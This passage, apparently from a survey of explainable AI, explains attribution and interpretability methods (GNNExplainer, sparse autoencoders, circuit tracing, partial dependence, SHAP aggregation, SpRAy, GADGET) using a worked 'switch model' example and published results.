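The results can also depend on the class, and *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates this with artificial data. Such an effect could arise if, for example, one class has a bump and the other is a flat line at zero. Replacing readings with zero removes the bump but leaves the flat line unchanged, so every attribution method would appear to fail on the flat class, however faithful it was.

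Some researchers simplify the series instead of changing the heatmap. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) replaces a series with a few straight segments and checks whether the classifier still assigns the same class. The simplified series were much better for interpretation than the originals, especially for seasonal data. The evaluation relied partly on language models that can read charts, so it is weaker evidence about human readers.

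### Graphs and learned masks

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network updates the numbers stored at each node by combining them with those of its neighbours, and repeats this several times. After three rounds, a node's numbers can depend on any node up to three edges away.

Gradient saliency works on numeric node features, such as an atom's charge. It is harder to apply to edges, because an edge is either present or absent. The gradient for an edge describes the effect of removing a small fraction of it, which is impossible in a real graph.

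The switch model shows why this matters, since its inputs are also all-or-nothing. A small ReLU network can compute the same outputs with a different formula:

f(A, B, G) = 10 × [max(0, 2A − 2G − 1) + max(0, 2B + 2G − 3)]

This network agrees with the original formula on all eight inputs. But at A=1, B=1, G=0, the formula's gradients are 10 for A, 0 for B and 0 for G, while the network's are 20, 0 and −20. The gradients differ only because the two functions behave differently on fractional inputs, which never occur.

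An analyst could test a graph's edges by deleting them one at a time, but this misses edges that can substitute for each other. If either of two bonds in a molecule is enough for a prediction, deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both look irrelevant. Trying every combination of edges takes too long, and SHAP has the same problem with combinations of features.

GNNExplainer, which Rex Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for a good combination with gradients. It gives each edge e an adjustable number mₑ, squeezes it into a value σ(mₑ) between 0 and 1, and multiplies whatever passes along the edge by that value. The network's own weights stay fixed. GNNExplainer then adjusts the edge numbers, step by step, to make this sum small:

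−log P(original prediction | masked graph) + λ₁ Σₑ σ(mₑ) + λ₂ Σₑ H(σ(mₑ))

The first term keeps the prediction likely, and the second favours few edges. H is the entropy, which is largest at 0.5, so the third term pushes each edge's value towards 0 or 1. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. The user then keeps the edges with the highest values. A similar mask can select the node features that matter.

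GNNExplainer's search can have several equally good answers. Suppose a node has four neighbours that each contribute 1, and the prediction needs a total of 2. Any two of the four edges are enough, so there are six equally good explanations. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask and returns one of them, without showing the reader that other edges would have worked as well. The mask also takes fractional values during the search, so the analyst should check that the final graph, with whole edges only, still gives the same prediction.

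Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs with planted motifs. In one dataset, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random network of 300 nodes and trained a graph neural network to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside one. They counted an explanation as correct if it picked out the edges of the house. GNNExplainer did better than plain gradients.

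Lukas Faber and colleagues described several flaws in such tests in 2021. The network may need only part of the house, just as it may need only part of a planted block in a time series, and a faithful explanation then scores lower for leaving out the rest. A network can also assign one class by default when it detects no evidence for the others, so there is no motif to highlight. The test can also be too easy. Every node of a house is at most two steps from the others, so a method that ignores the network and returns the nearest edges can score well.

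GNNExplainer explains individual predictions. XGNN, which Hao Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a global method for graph networks. It builds a new graph edge by edge, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find additions that raise the network's score for a chosen class. For molecules, it also applies rules such as limits on how many bonds an atom can have. A chemist can judge from the resulting graph whether the network has learned a sensible pattern.

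The result is one example of what the network responds to, and other patterns may lead to the same class. For the switch model, a search like this might return A=1, B=0, G=0, which gives the maximum output of 10 but doesn't show that the output depends on B instead of A when G is 1. The constructed graph may also be unlike any in the data. It would then show how the network responds to that graph, but little about how it classifies real molecules.

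### Whether the model, the data or the evaluation is at fault

The best evidence that a network can cause the failure is an experiment by Ismail and colleagues, who changed the network but kept the data and attribution methods the same. A convolutional network that read the whole series as one picture gave heatmaps that separated informative cells from the rest. With a temporal convolutional network (TCN), the heatmaps found the right time steps but spread across all measurements at those steps. Ismail and colleagues do not know the exact mechanism, and they caution against treating time series as pictures in general because this often makes the predictions worse. The network is probably also the cause of Grad-CAM's poor results on transformers, since attention weakens the link between a position in the network and a position in the image.

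Even if every score is correct, a heatmap with one score per reading cannot show a frequency or a delay such as "five seconds later". Changing the network would not help, because this limit comes from the data together with the form of the explanation. Overcoming it requires other units, such as frequencies or pairs of events. Graphs pose a similar problem because their edges are either present or absent, and GNNExplainer handles this by approximation.

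Evaluation failures are the hardest to tell apart from the others, because a low score on a planted block or motif can mean either that the method missed what the network used or that the network never used it. More datasets with planted patterns won't resolve this. Researchers need time-series and graph networks whose workings they know in advance, like the hand-built image networks in AttributionLab.

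## Explanations from inside a neural network

The first layer of a neural network turns the input, whether words, image patches or sensor readings, into lists of numbers, and later layers compute new lists from earlier ones. A method that analyzes these internal numbers could therefore work in much the same way on any data. Its users would not have to choose image patches or decide what replaces a missing word, as they do with LIME and SHAP.

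In the small ReLU network that computes the switch model, one internal unit is active only when A is 1 and G is 0, and the other only when B and G are both 1. Reading these two units gives the correct global explanation, including the role of G, which cannot be seen from its SHAP value of zero.

Units in large networks are rarely this easy to interpret, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many units.

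### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent three concepts. Arabic text adds 1 to the first unit, a scientific citation adds 1 to the second, and medical text subtracts 1 from both. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover the three concepts from the two numbers:

1. Run the trained network, unchanged, on a large body of data and record the activity h of one layer.
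2. Encode h by multiplying it by learned weights, which gives one number for each feature. There are usually many more features than units.
3. Set most of these numbers to zero, so that only a few features are active.
4. Decode by adding up the active features. Each has its own direction, a fixed list of numbers that the decoder multiplies by the feature's strength.
5. Compare the result with h, adjust the SAE's weights to reduce the loss, and repeat.

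O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the standard form, which in slightly different notation is:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(a)

Here, a is the list of feature strengths, ĥ is the reconstructed activity, and the W and b terms are learned weights and offsets. The function σ sets weak features to zero, for example by keeping only the k strongest. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error. S(a) measures how much feature activity the SAE used, and λ sets how much this counts toward the loss.

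In the example, an encoder can use the first unit's value as the strength of Arabic, the second unit's value as the strength of citations, and minus half their sum as the strength of medical text. It then sets any negative result to zero.

| Text (each concept at strength 2) | Activity | Arabic, citation, medical | Rebuilt activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | (−2, −2) | 0, 0, 2 | (−2, −2) |
| Arabic with a citation | (2, 2) | 2, 2, 0 | (2, 2) |
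| Arabic and medical | (0, −2) | 0, 0, 1 | (−1, −1) |

The SAE's output is exactly right for the first two texts. In the third, the two concepts partly cancel in the first unit, and the SAE does not detect the Arabic. The method works best when concepts that share units rarely occur together.

The trade-off in the loss can also distort a feature the SAE has found. If S(a) adds up the strengths and λ is 1, the loss for the medical text is 2 when the SAE rebuilds it perfectly. Lowering the feature's strength to 1.75 adds an error of 0.125 but reduces the loss to 1.875, so training favours the less accurate reconstruction. O'Neill and colleagues call this shrinkage and avoid it by penalising the number of active features instead of their strengths.

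An SAE's features have no names, so researchers or language models write a label for each one, such as "Arabic text", based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers then test whether the label predicts when the feature is active on new inputs.

The resulting dictionary of features is global, since the same features and directions apply to every input. But the network may not use every feature it represents when it makes predictions. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing what a model encodes with why it makes a prediction. To explain a particular output, researchers must find which features led to it.

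### Tracing one output

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining a language model from the inside, which Anthropic researchers applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model. Such a model has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process it within each position. The method replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the activity it is given. In the cross-layer version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

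The transcoder is an imperfect surrogate for the network's inner workings. On an 18-layer test model, the version with transcoder features chose the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens and tokens the original model got wrong. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors for the prompt in question. They add an error node wherever the transcoder departs from the original, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

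A(s→t) = strength of s × weight from s to t

If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, the edge between them has a value of 2. These edges join the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs into the attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

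Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku outputs "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a path in the graph from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", alongside a more direct route from "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a plausible graph, because the researchers changed the model itself and correctly predicted the effect.

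However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the successful graphs capture just a small part of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues trace many of the failures to the method's design. The method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. When Haiku is asked to choose between three dates for the end of the Second World War, it picks option B, and the graph shows little more than that it copied the letter B. Error nodes also make the model's processing of unusual text hard to trace. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

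The graphs also leave out features whose inactivity matters. An inactive feature has a strength of zero, so all its edges are zero, just as gradient × input gives G no credit in the switch model when G is 0. In Haiku, for example, a "can't answer" feature stays off because the model recognises a name.

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and its accuracy depends on how many layers one traces an effect through. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the graph's ranking of their influence on other features matched the measured effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. They also applied the same disturbance to the corrected model and the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

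### From single prompts to the whole model

An attribution graph is local because its attention patterns and error nodes are specific to one prompt. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they form a global wiring diagram. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections "rather difficult to understand".

One reason is interference. In the three-concept example, a later feature that detects Arabic by reading the first unit also receives a negative signal from medical text, because both concepts use that unit. The wiring diagram therefore connects the two concepts even if they never occur together. Large dictionaries contain vast numbers of these meaningless connections. Another reason is that many real connections run through attention, which the basic diagram leaves out.

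Ameisen and colleagues reduced the interference by giving more weight to connections between features that are active together, and many more of the remaining connections made sense. However, this weighting makes the explanation depend on the choice of data again. It can also discard a connection through which one feature prevents another from activating, because the two are never active together.

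They had more success on a narrow task. They ran their 18-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the 2,931 features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for writing a number that ends in 5. The result is a regional explanation, since it covers all of these sums but nothing else the model can do.

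Attention has since become easier to explain. An attention score can be written as a sum over pairs of features, one at the position the model attends from and one at the position it attends to. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) list the pairs that contribute most. On the question about the war, they found that the model attends to the option where a "correct answer" feature is active. Moving that feature to a different option changed the model's answer.

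To identify which attention components carry each connection, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder features with SAE features at every layer. Effects that pass through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and the researchers warn that these attributions may be uninterpretable or highly specific to one prompt. Their method therefore explains more of each prompt, but its explanations may be harder to generalise to other prompts.

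Other researchers have made the graphs easier to produce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for popular open-weight models. With existing transcoders, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) produced a graph in seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model it studied, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and in a minute or two for one with 14 billion. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the differences between a base model and a second model, so it doesn't have to explain everything they share. In preliminary work on single features, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help to predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour.

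### Time series, proteins and images

For *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained six SAEs, each with 8,192 features, at different points in Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. Chronos sorts each reading into one of 4,096 bins and processes the bins much as a language model processes words. Mishra labeled the features using artificial series with known trends, jumps and cycles.

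Some of the features he found were for seasonal patterns and for high and low frequencies, which a heatmap with one score per reading cannot show. The middle of the encoder (the half of the model that reads the series) had 1,024 features for upward jumps and only 45 for seasonality, while the last encoder layer had 1,439 for seasonality. However, 82.8% of all features received no label.

Mishra also removed features one at a time in 392 experiments, and the forecasts got worse every time. He concludes that all the tested features matter to the model, but his results cast doubt on this. In one set of 200 features from the last encoder layer, removing any single feature raised the forecast error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But when he removed all 200 cumulatively, the error stayed flat, at 3.59 near the start and 3.58 at the end.

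If removing any one feature really raised the error by 2.37, removing 200 should have ruined the forecasts. The SAE's own reconstruction error is a more likely cause of the increase, since every test passes the activity through the SAE, and Mishra does not say whether his baseline forecasts did too. The evidence from the middle of the encoder is stronger, because removing one feature there raised the error by 38.61, against a median of 1.26, and a shared reconstruction error cannot explain so large a difference. But removing 64 features together brought the total error to only 25.32, so the effects of individual features do not simply add up.

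In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from 48 hours of intensive care data. They note that standard SAEs often find features tied to a single token, which are a poor match for a condition that develops over hours. In their redesigned SAE, each feature covers up to four stretches of time and a small set of measurements. A second network then selects the features that matter for each patient.

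They trained a separate SAE for each of five networks. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the events a method ranked highest with the nearest other values from the same patient and recorded how far the prediction moved. The table, where higher scores are better, compares their method with the best of the others, which in every case was Ismail and colleagues' two-step repair for heatmaps.

| Network | Redesigned SAE | Best other method |
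|---|---|---|
| Transformer on binned values | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| The same, with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.054 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 |

The SAE performed best on four of the five networks. The selector alone does not explain this, because it scored only 0.038 when Yeo and colleagues trained it on the networks' raw activity, without a dictionary. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 feature labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. These ratings measure how plausible the labels are, and the language model that wrote the labels can produce plausible medical wording for almost anything.

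The case for using SAEs on proteins depends on hypotheses that still need testing in a laboratory. *Position*, an article on what SAEs are good for (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Etowah Adams and colleagues, who trained SAEs on protein language models. These models read a protein as a sequence of amino acids, much as other language models read a sentence. Adams and colleagues found features that predicted properties such as how well a protein withstands heat.

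The form of the data can matter even to a method whose only input is numbers. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, gave a standard SAE pictures of a handwritten digit moving across the frame. The SAE switched features as the digit moved, because each feature has a strength but no location. Standard SAEs also failed at image resolutions that were not used in training. The paper's redesigned SAE gives each feature a map of where it is active, so it could follow the digit with the same features and handle new resolutions.

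Researchers have also extended circuit tracing to models that work with images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for models that process images and text together, although human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Its findings carried over fully from one version of the FLUX.1 image generator to another, but only partly to SD3.5-medium, where attempts to correct an object's usual colour by changing the features identified in the graph still destroyed the object in a third of cases.

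*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a recent review, covers models that control robots by turning camera images and instructions into movements, as well as language and vision models. Including robot-control models makes them an accepted subject for these methods, but it is not evidence of how well the methods work on them.

### Other architectures and shared dictionaries

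Circuit tracing relies on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output and from which later layers read. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains that this lets researchers calculate one feature's contribution to a later one with a single multiplication of two lists of numbers. The calculation works for both text and images because it depends on the architecture, not the data. A network that combines its layers differently would need a different calculation.

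An SAE needs only a layer whose activity it can rebuild, but the choice of network still matters. Yeo and colleagues attribute their poor result on STraTS to an averaging step that mixes the measurements, so the SAE can no longer match activity to the measurement it came from. Their best result was on HyMaTE, which combines a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. State-space models process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it, instead of using attention to look back at earlier steps. This is encouraging, but HyMaTE is a hybrid, so this result does not show how well SAEs would work on a pure state-space model.

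A new network usually needs a new dictionary, and dictionaries can be large. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 features for a model with only 12 layers. Closely related models can sometimes share a dictionary. A 2024 post on GreaterWrong, a site for discussions of AI and rationality, reports that SAEs usually transfer between a base model and the chat model made from it.

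Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, train one dictionary on several models at once. The models process the same text, and each feature has one strength shared across the models but a separate direction in each. This only works if the models can process the same inputs. A hospital could use a crosscoder to compare two models that process the same patient records, but not to link a records model to one that takes X-rays as input.

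Tree ensembles have no internal activity of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the list of leaves that an input reaches, one in each tree. This list is sparse, and each leaf has a readable meaning, such as "G is 0 and A is 1" in a tree for the switch model. SAEs were designed to separate concepts that share the same units, whereas a large forest is hard to understand because it has so many leaves. Someone could train an SAE on the lists of leaves, but its features would mainly show which leaves tend to occur together in the data.

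Many users, including most customers and some auditors, also lack access to a network's internals. Oublal and colleagues avoid this problem by training their SAE on the time series itself. They alter the features it finds, turn the result back into a series and observe how the model's output changes. This works on any model that takes time series, including a tree ensemble. But the features then describe patterns in the data, which the model may not represent internally. Like LIME, this use of an SAE tests the model on altered inputs, but it alters learned patterns instead of segments.

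### Whether there is one correct set of features

Several findings count against the idea that every network has one true set of features, called canonical features. If it did, a good enough SAE would find them, and researchers could treat its dictionary as a list of the network's concepts. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs learned substantially different features. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only around 30% appeared in both runs.

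The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. As the dictionary grows, a general feature often splits into narrower ones. A narrow feature can also replace a general one on some inputs, so that the general feature comes to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Features became less general as the transcoder grew.

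Features in a larger SAE dictionary can still be combinations of simpler ones. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one's features and found that a feature for Einstein combined features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A feature with a clear label may still fail to activate on relevant text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, only 82 (about 6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. But the test had already excluded nearly four fifths of the features sampled, many of them because they were rare or needed longer context. On average, features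 in larger dictionaries were also active on a smaller share of the new texts.

The best evidence on the other side is that separate training runs can produce similar features. When Yeo and colleagues repeated their whole training process, matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.724 and shared 77% of their measurements. Agreement was probably easier because their SAE has only 1,280 features and its design restricts what a feature can be. Sawant and Krejčí also describe the broader universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. This could be true even if SAEs divide those circuits differently each time.

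These results support treating a dictionary as one useful description among several. The choice of training data also affects which description researchers get. SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained only on medical text explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in the model's activity than general-purpose SAEs did. The researchers argue that narrow dictionaries are the better approach, which would mean giving up on a single dictionary for everything a model does.

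### Known and unknown concepts

Simple methods often beat SAEs when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which a classifier that used the language model's activity directly did at least as well as one that used SAE features. In another comparison, prompting worked better than SAEs for making a model include a given concept in its answers. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

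Peng and colleagues reply that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows the right concept in advance. In one study they describe, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines to learn what makes people click. They picked out the features that predicted clicks and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful.

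This use also doesn't require reliable features. If an SAE feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more clicks, the researcher can have people or a language model mark every headline about a protest, then count the clicks directly. The result doesn't depend on whether the feature missed some of those headlines or whether a second SAE would have divided the topic differently.

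Failing to find a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not prove that the model doesn't represent the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features. An auditor who searched that SAE for one of the missing boroughs could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent it.

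## Local and global explanations of the same model

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary applies to every input, while an attribution graph explains one output. Researchers have found it hard to move from one kind of explanation to the other, and the same difficulty arises with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. A global summary can be right on average but wrong about every individual case, and many accurate local explanations may not reveal the pattern that connects them.

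### Average effects

Partial dependence is a common global summary for tables. It shows how the average prediction changes as an analyst varies one feature. To draw the curve for income in a loan model, the analyst sets every applicant's income to 20,000, leaves the other columns alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this at 30,000 and so on:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other features of case i)

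In the switch model, setting A to 1 in all eight inputs gives an average output of 7.5, and setting it to 0 gives 2.5, so A has an average effect of 5. B also has an average effect of 5. G has an average effect of 0 because the average output is 5 whichever value G takes. In individual cases, however, A changes the output by 10 when G is 0 and by nothing when G is 1, so its effect is never 5.

An analyst can see such differences by drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, before averaging. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working days and days off, and the average curve hides this. ICE curves show that the cases differ, but not which feature is responsible.

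Partial dependence also runs the model on unrealistic inputs, as marginal averaging does in SHAP. If an analyst sets the floor area of every home to 200 square metres, some of the homes will be one-room flats of that size. Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce this problem by comparing only nearby values. The analyst divides floor area into short intervals. For each home between 190 and 200 square metres, the analyst subtracts the prediction at 190 from the prediction at 200, with the home's other features unchanged. The average of these differences is the effect for that interval, and the curve adds up the effects from the smallest interval to the largest:

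ALEⱼ(v) = Σ over intervals k up to v of the average of [ f(upper end of k, other features of case i) − f(lower end of k, other features of case i) ]

Each average covers only the homes in interval k. Short intervals may contain too few homes for a reliable average, while long ones reintroduce the unrealistic combinations.

A yes/no input can only step from 0 to 1, so ALE gives the same effects as partial dependence for the switch model (5, 5 and 0). ALE handles correlated features, but it still averages over cases where the model behaves differently.

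### Global surrogates

To build a global surrogate, an analyst runs the model on many inputs, fits a readable model to its predictions and measures how closely the two models agree. The best linear surrogate for the switch model is 5 × A + 5 × B, which accounts for half of the variance in the output. A decision tree with four leaves can match the model exactly by splitting first on G and then on A or B.

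Standard tree-fitting software wouldn't find that tree. At each step it makes the split that most reduces the error, and splitting on G first doesn't reduce the error, because the average output is 5 on both sides. The software would start with A or B and end up with six leaves. The resulting tree is also right on all eight inputs, but it splits on G in two separate branches, so a reader could easily miss that G determines whether the output depends on A or B.

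Global surrogates can also give poor local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation to classifiers whose important words they knew, then used the approximation's gradient to explain single predictions. This recovered few of the important words, while LIME recovered more than 90%. They think this is probably because a classifier with so many input features is hard to approximate everywhere at once.

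### Length and the language of explanation

A global explanation can be much longer than a local one, as a larger version of the switch model shows. Suppose k yes/no switches select one of 2ᵏ other inputs, and the output is 10 times the selected input. In the original model, k = 1.

Ten switches can select any one of 1,024 inputs. The ten switches and the input they select, eleven features in all, are enough to determine any one prediction. A full case table, which lists the selected input for every setting of the switches, has 1,024 rows. Partial dependence is almost useless here because each selectable input has an average effect of 10/1,024, or about 0.01, and each switch has an average effect of zero.

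A regional explanation can be almost as short as a local one. Fixing nine switches defines a region in which the tenth selects between two inputs, as G does in the original model. But covering the whole model takes 512 such regions.

One sentence also describes the whole model exactly: the output is 10 times the input whose number is given in binary by the ten switches. The trade-off between an explanation's scope and its length therefore depends on the language it uses. The trade-off is severe if the explanation has to be a table of cases, but disappears if it can refer to binary numbers.

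This is less helpful in practice than it sounds. The designer of the ten-switch model already knows the sentence, but an analyst who sees only inputs and outputs has to discover it. A model trained on real data may not follow any rule that short.

### Combining local explanations

Another way to explain a whole model is to explain many single predictions and combine the results. Ribeiro and colleagues extended LIME to choose a few representative cases for a person to read. The procedure explains every case and gives each feature an overall importance, which is the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across these explanations. It then repeatedly adds the case whose explanation covers the most importance not yet covered. This strategy is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

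With a narrow neighbourhood, local explanations of two cases can together cover all three inputs of the switch model, if A and G matter in one case and B and G in the other. A reader might guess from these that G determines whether the model uses A or B, but neither explanation includes that rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied on clues such as email headers and the names of frequent posters, and the other was trained on cleaned data. The first scored higher on the usual test data, 94.0% to 88.6%, but lower on newly collected web pages, 57.3% to 69.0%.

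Participants, 100 in each condition, saw explanations for six documents and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They were much better at choosing the cleaned version when the procedure had selected the documents than when the documents were chosen at random.

The procedure counts a feature as covered once it appears in any selected case, regardless of whether the feature raised or lowered the score. If a higher income helps some applicants and hurts others, the reader may see only one of these effects.

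Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many cases. Over the eight input combinations of the switch model, A and B each average 2.5, because each gets 3.75 when G selects it and 1.25 when G does not. G averages 1.25, which is better than partial dependence, where G gets zero importance. But G still ranks last, although flipping any one of the three inputs changes the output in half of the cases. The averages also don't show that G determines whether A or B affects the output.

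Some scientists use these averages to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that this can go wrong even if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. They found an example with data arranged in a ring, but a small grid is enough to show the problem. Suppose a model has two inputs and the data contain only the four combinations in bold, equally often:

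| | Second input = 0 | Second input = 1 | Second input = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input = 0 | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| First input = 1 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| First input = 2 | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

When the second input is 1, changing the first from 0 to 2 changes the output from 1 to −1. But with marginal averaging, the first input's SHAP value is zero in all four cases.

In the case where the output is 1, fixing the first input at 0 lowers the average output from 0 to −1 because of the −3s in the corners. If the second input is already fixed, fixing the first raises the average from 0 to 1. The two effects cancel, so outputs for combinations that never occur hide the importance of the first input.

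The solution is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The cases being explained then include the corners, where the first input's SHAP values are 2 or −2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that after shuffling, an analyst can safely discard a feature with a small average. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, however accurately it estimates the exact values. A large average is harder to interpret, since the feature may matter only for combinations that never occur.

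Averaging is even less useful for images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that may recognise some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average heatmap then just highlights the centre of the picture.

Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts the heatmaps into groups instead of averaging them. It computes a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, clusters similar heatmaps and leaves a person to inspect the groups. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to an older type of image classifier, they found four ways of recognising a horse:

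- a horse and rider
- a source tag in the corner of upright pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag in the corner of wide pictures

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse", which confirmed that the classifier was using it. SpRAy also revealed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand.

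Two of the four groups show the same strategy. SpRAy separates them because the tag sits in a different place in upright and wide pictures, and SpRAy compares where heatmaps are bright, not what the image shows there. This is less of a problem for brain scans, where the same structure usually lies in about the same place. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to such scans.

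*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy, calls the number of clusters a critical choice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on small datasets in which very few images went against the shortcut. SpRAy struggled with this imbalance and with complex features. These limits are serious because an auditor would want to find such strong shortcuts.

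Naming the parts of an object lets one explanation apply to images where those parts appear in different positions. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) look for the smallest sets of image patches that keep at least 90% of the classifier's score when the rest of the image is blurred. They translate each set into a rule made of part names, such as "head, wing and beak", and choose a short list of rules that together cover the images of a class.

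Someone first has to label the parts in some of the images, which for two of the datasets meant 15% of the images in each class. Software then transferred the labels to other images, with an average accuracy of 84% on a dataset where the correct labels were known. The rules also don't describe what the parts look like, so the same rule may hold for several species of bird.

### Regional explanations

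Regional methods divide the inputs into groups within which the model behaves consistently, then summarise each group. Herbinger and colleagues' method, GADGET, starts with the ICE curves for each feature. It shifts each curve so that its average is zero, then adds up the squared distances between the curves and their mean. This sum is large when a feature affects different cases in different ways. GADGET then looks for the split of the inputs that reduces the sum most.

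In the switch model, splitting on G reduces the sum to zero, while splitting on A or B only halves it. GADGET therefore splits on G first, unlike a standard decision tree. Partial dependence is then exact in each half. When G is 0, A has an effect of 10 and B has none, and when G is 1, the effects are swapped.

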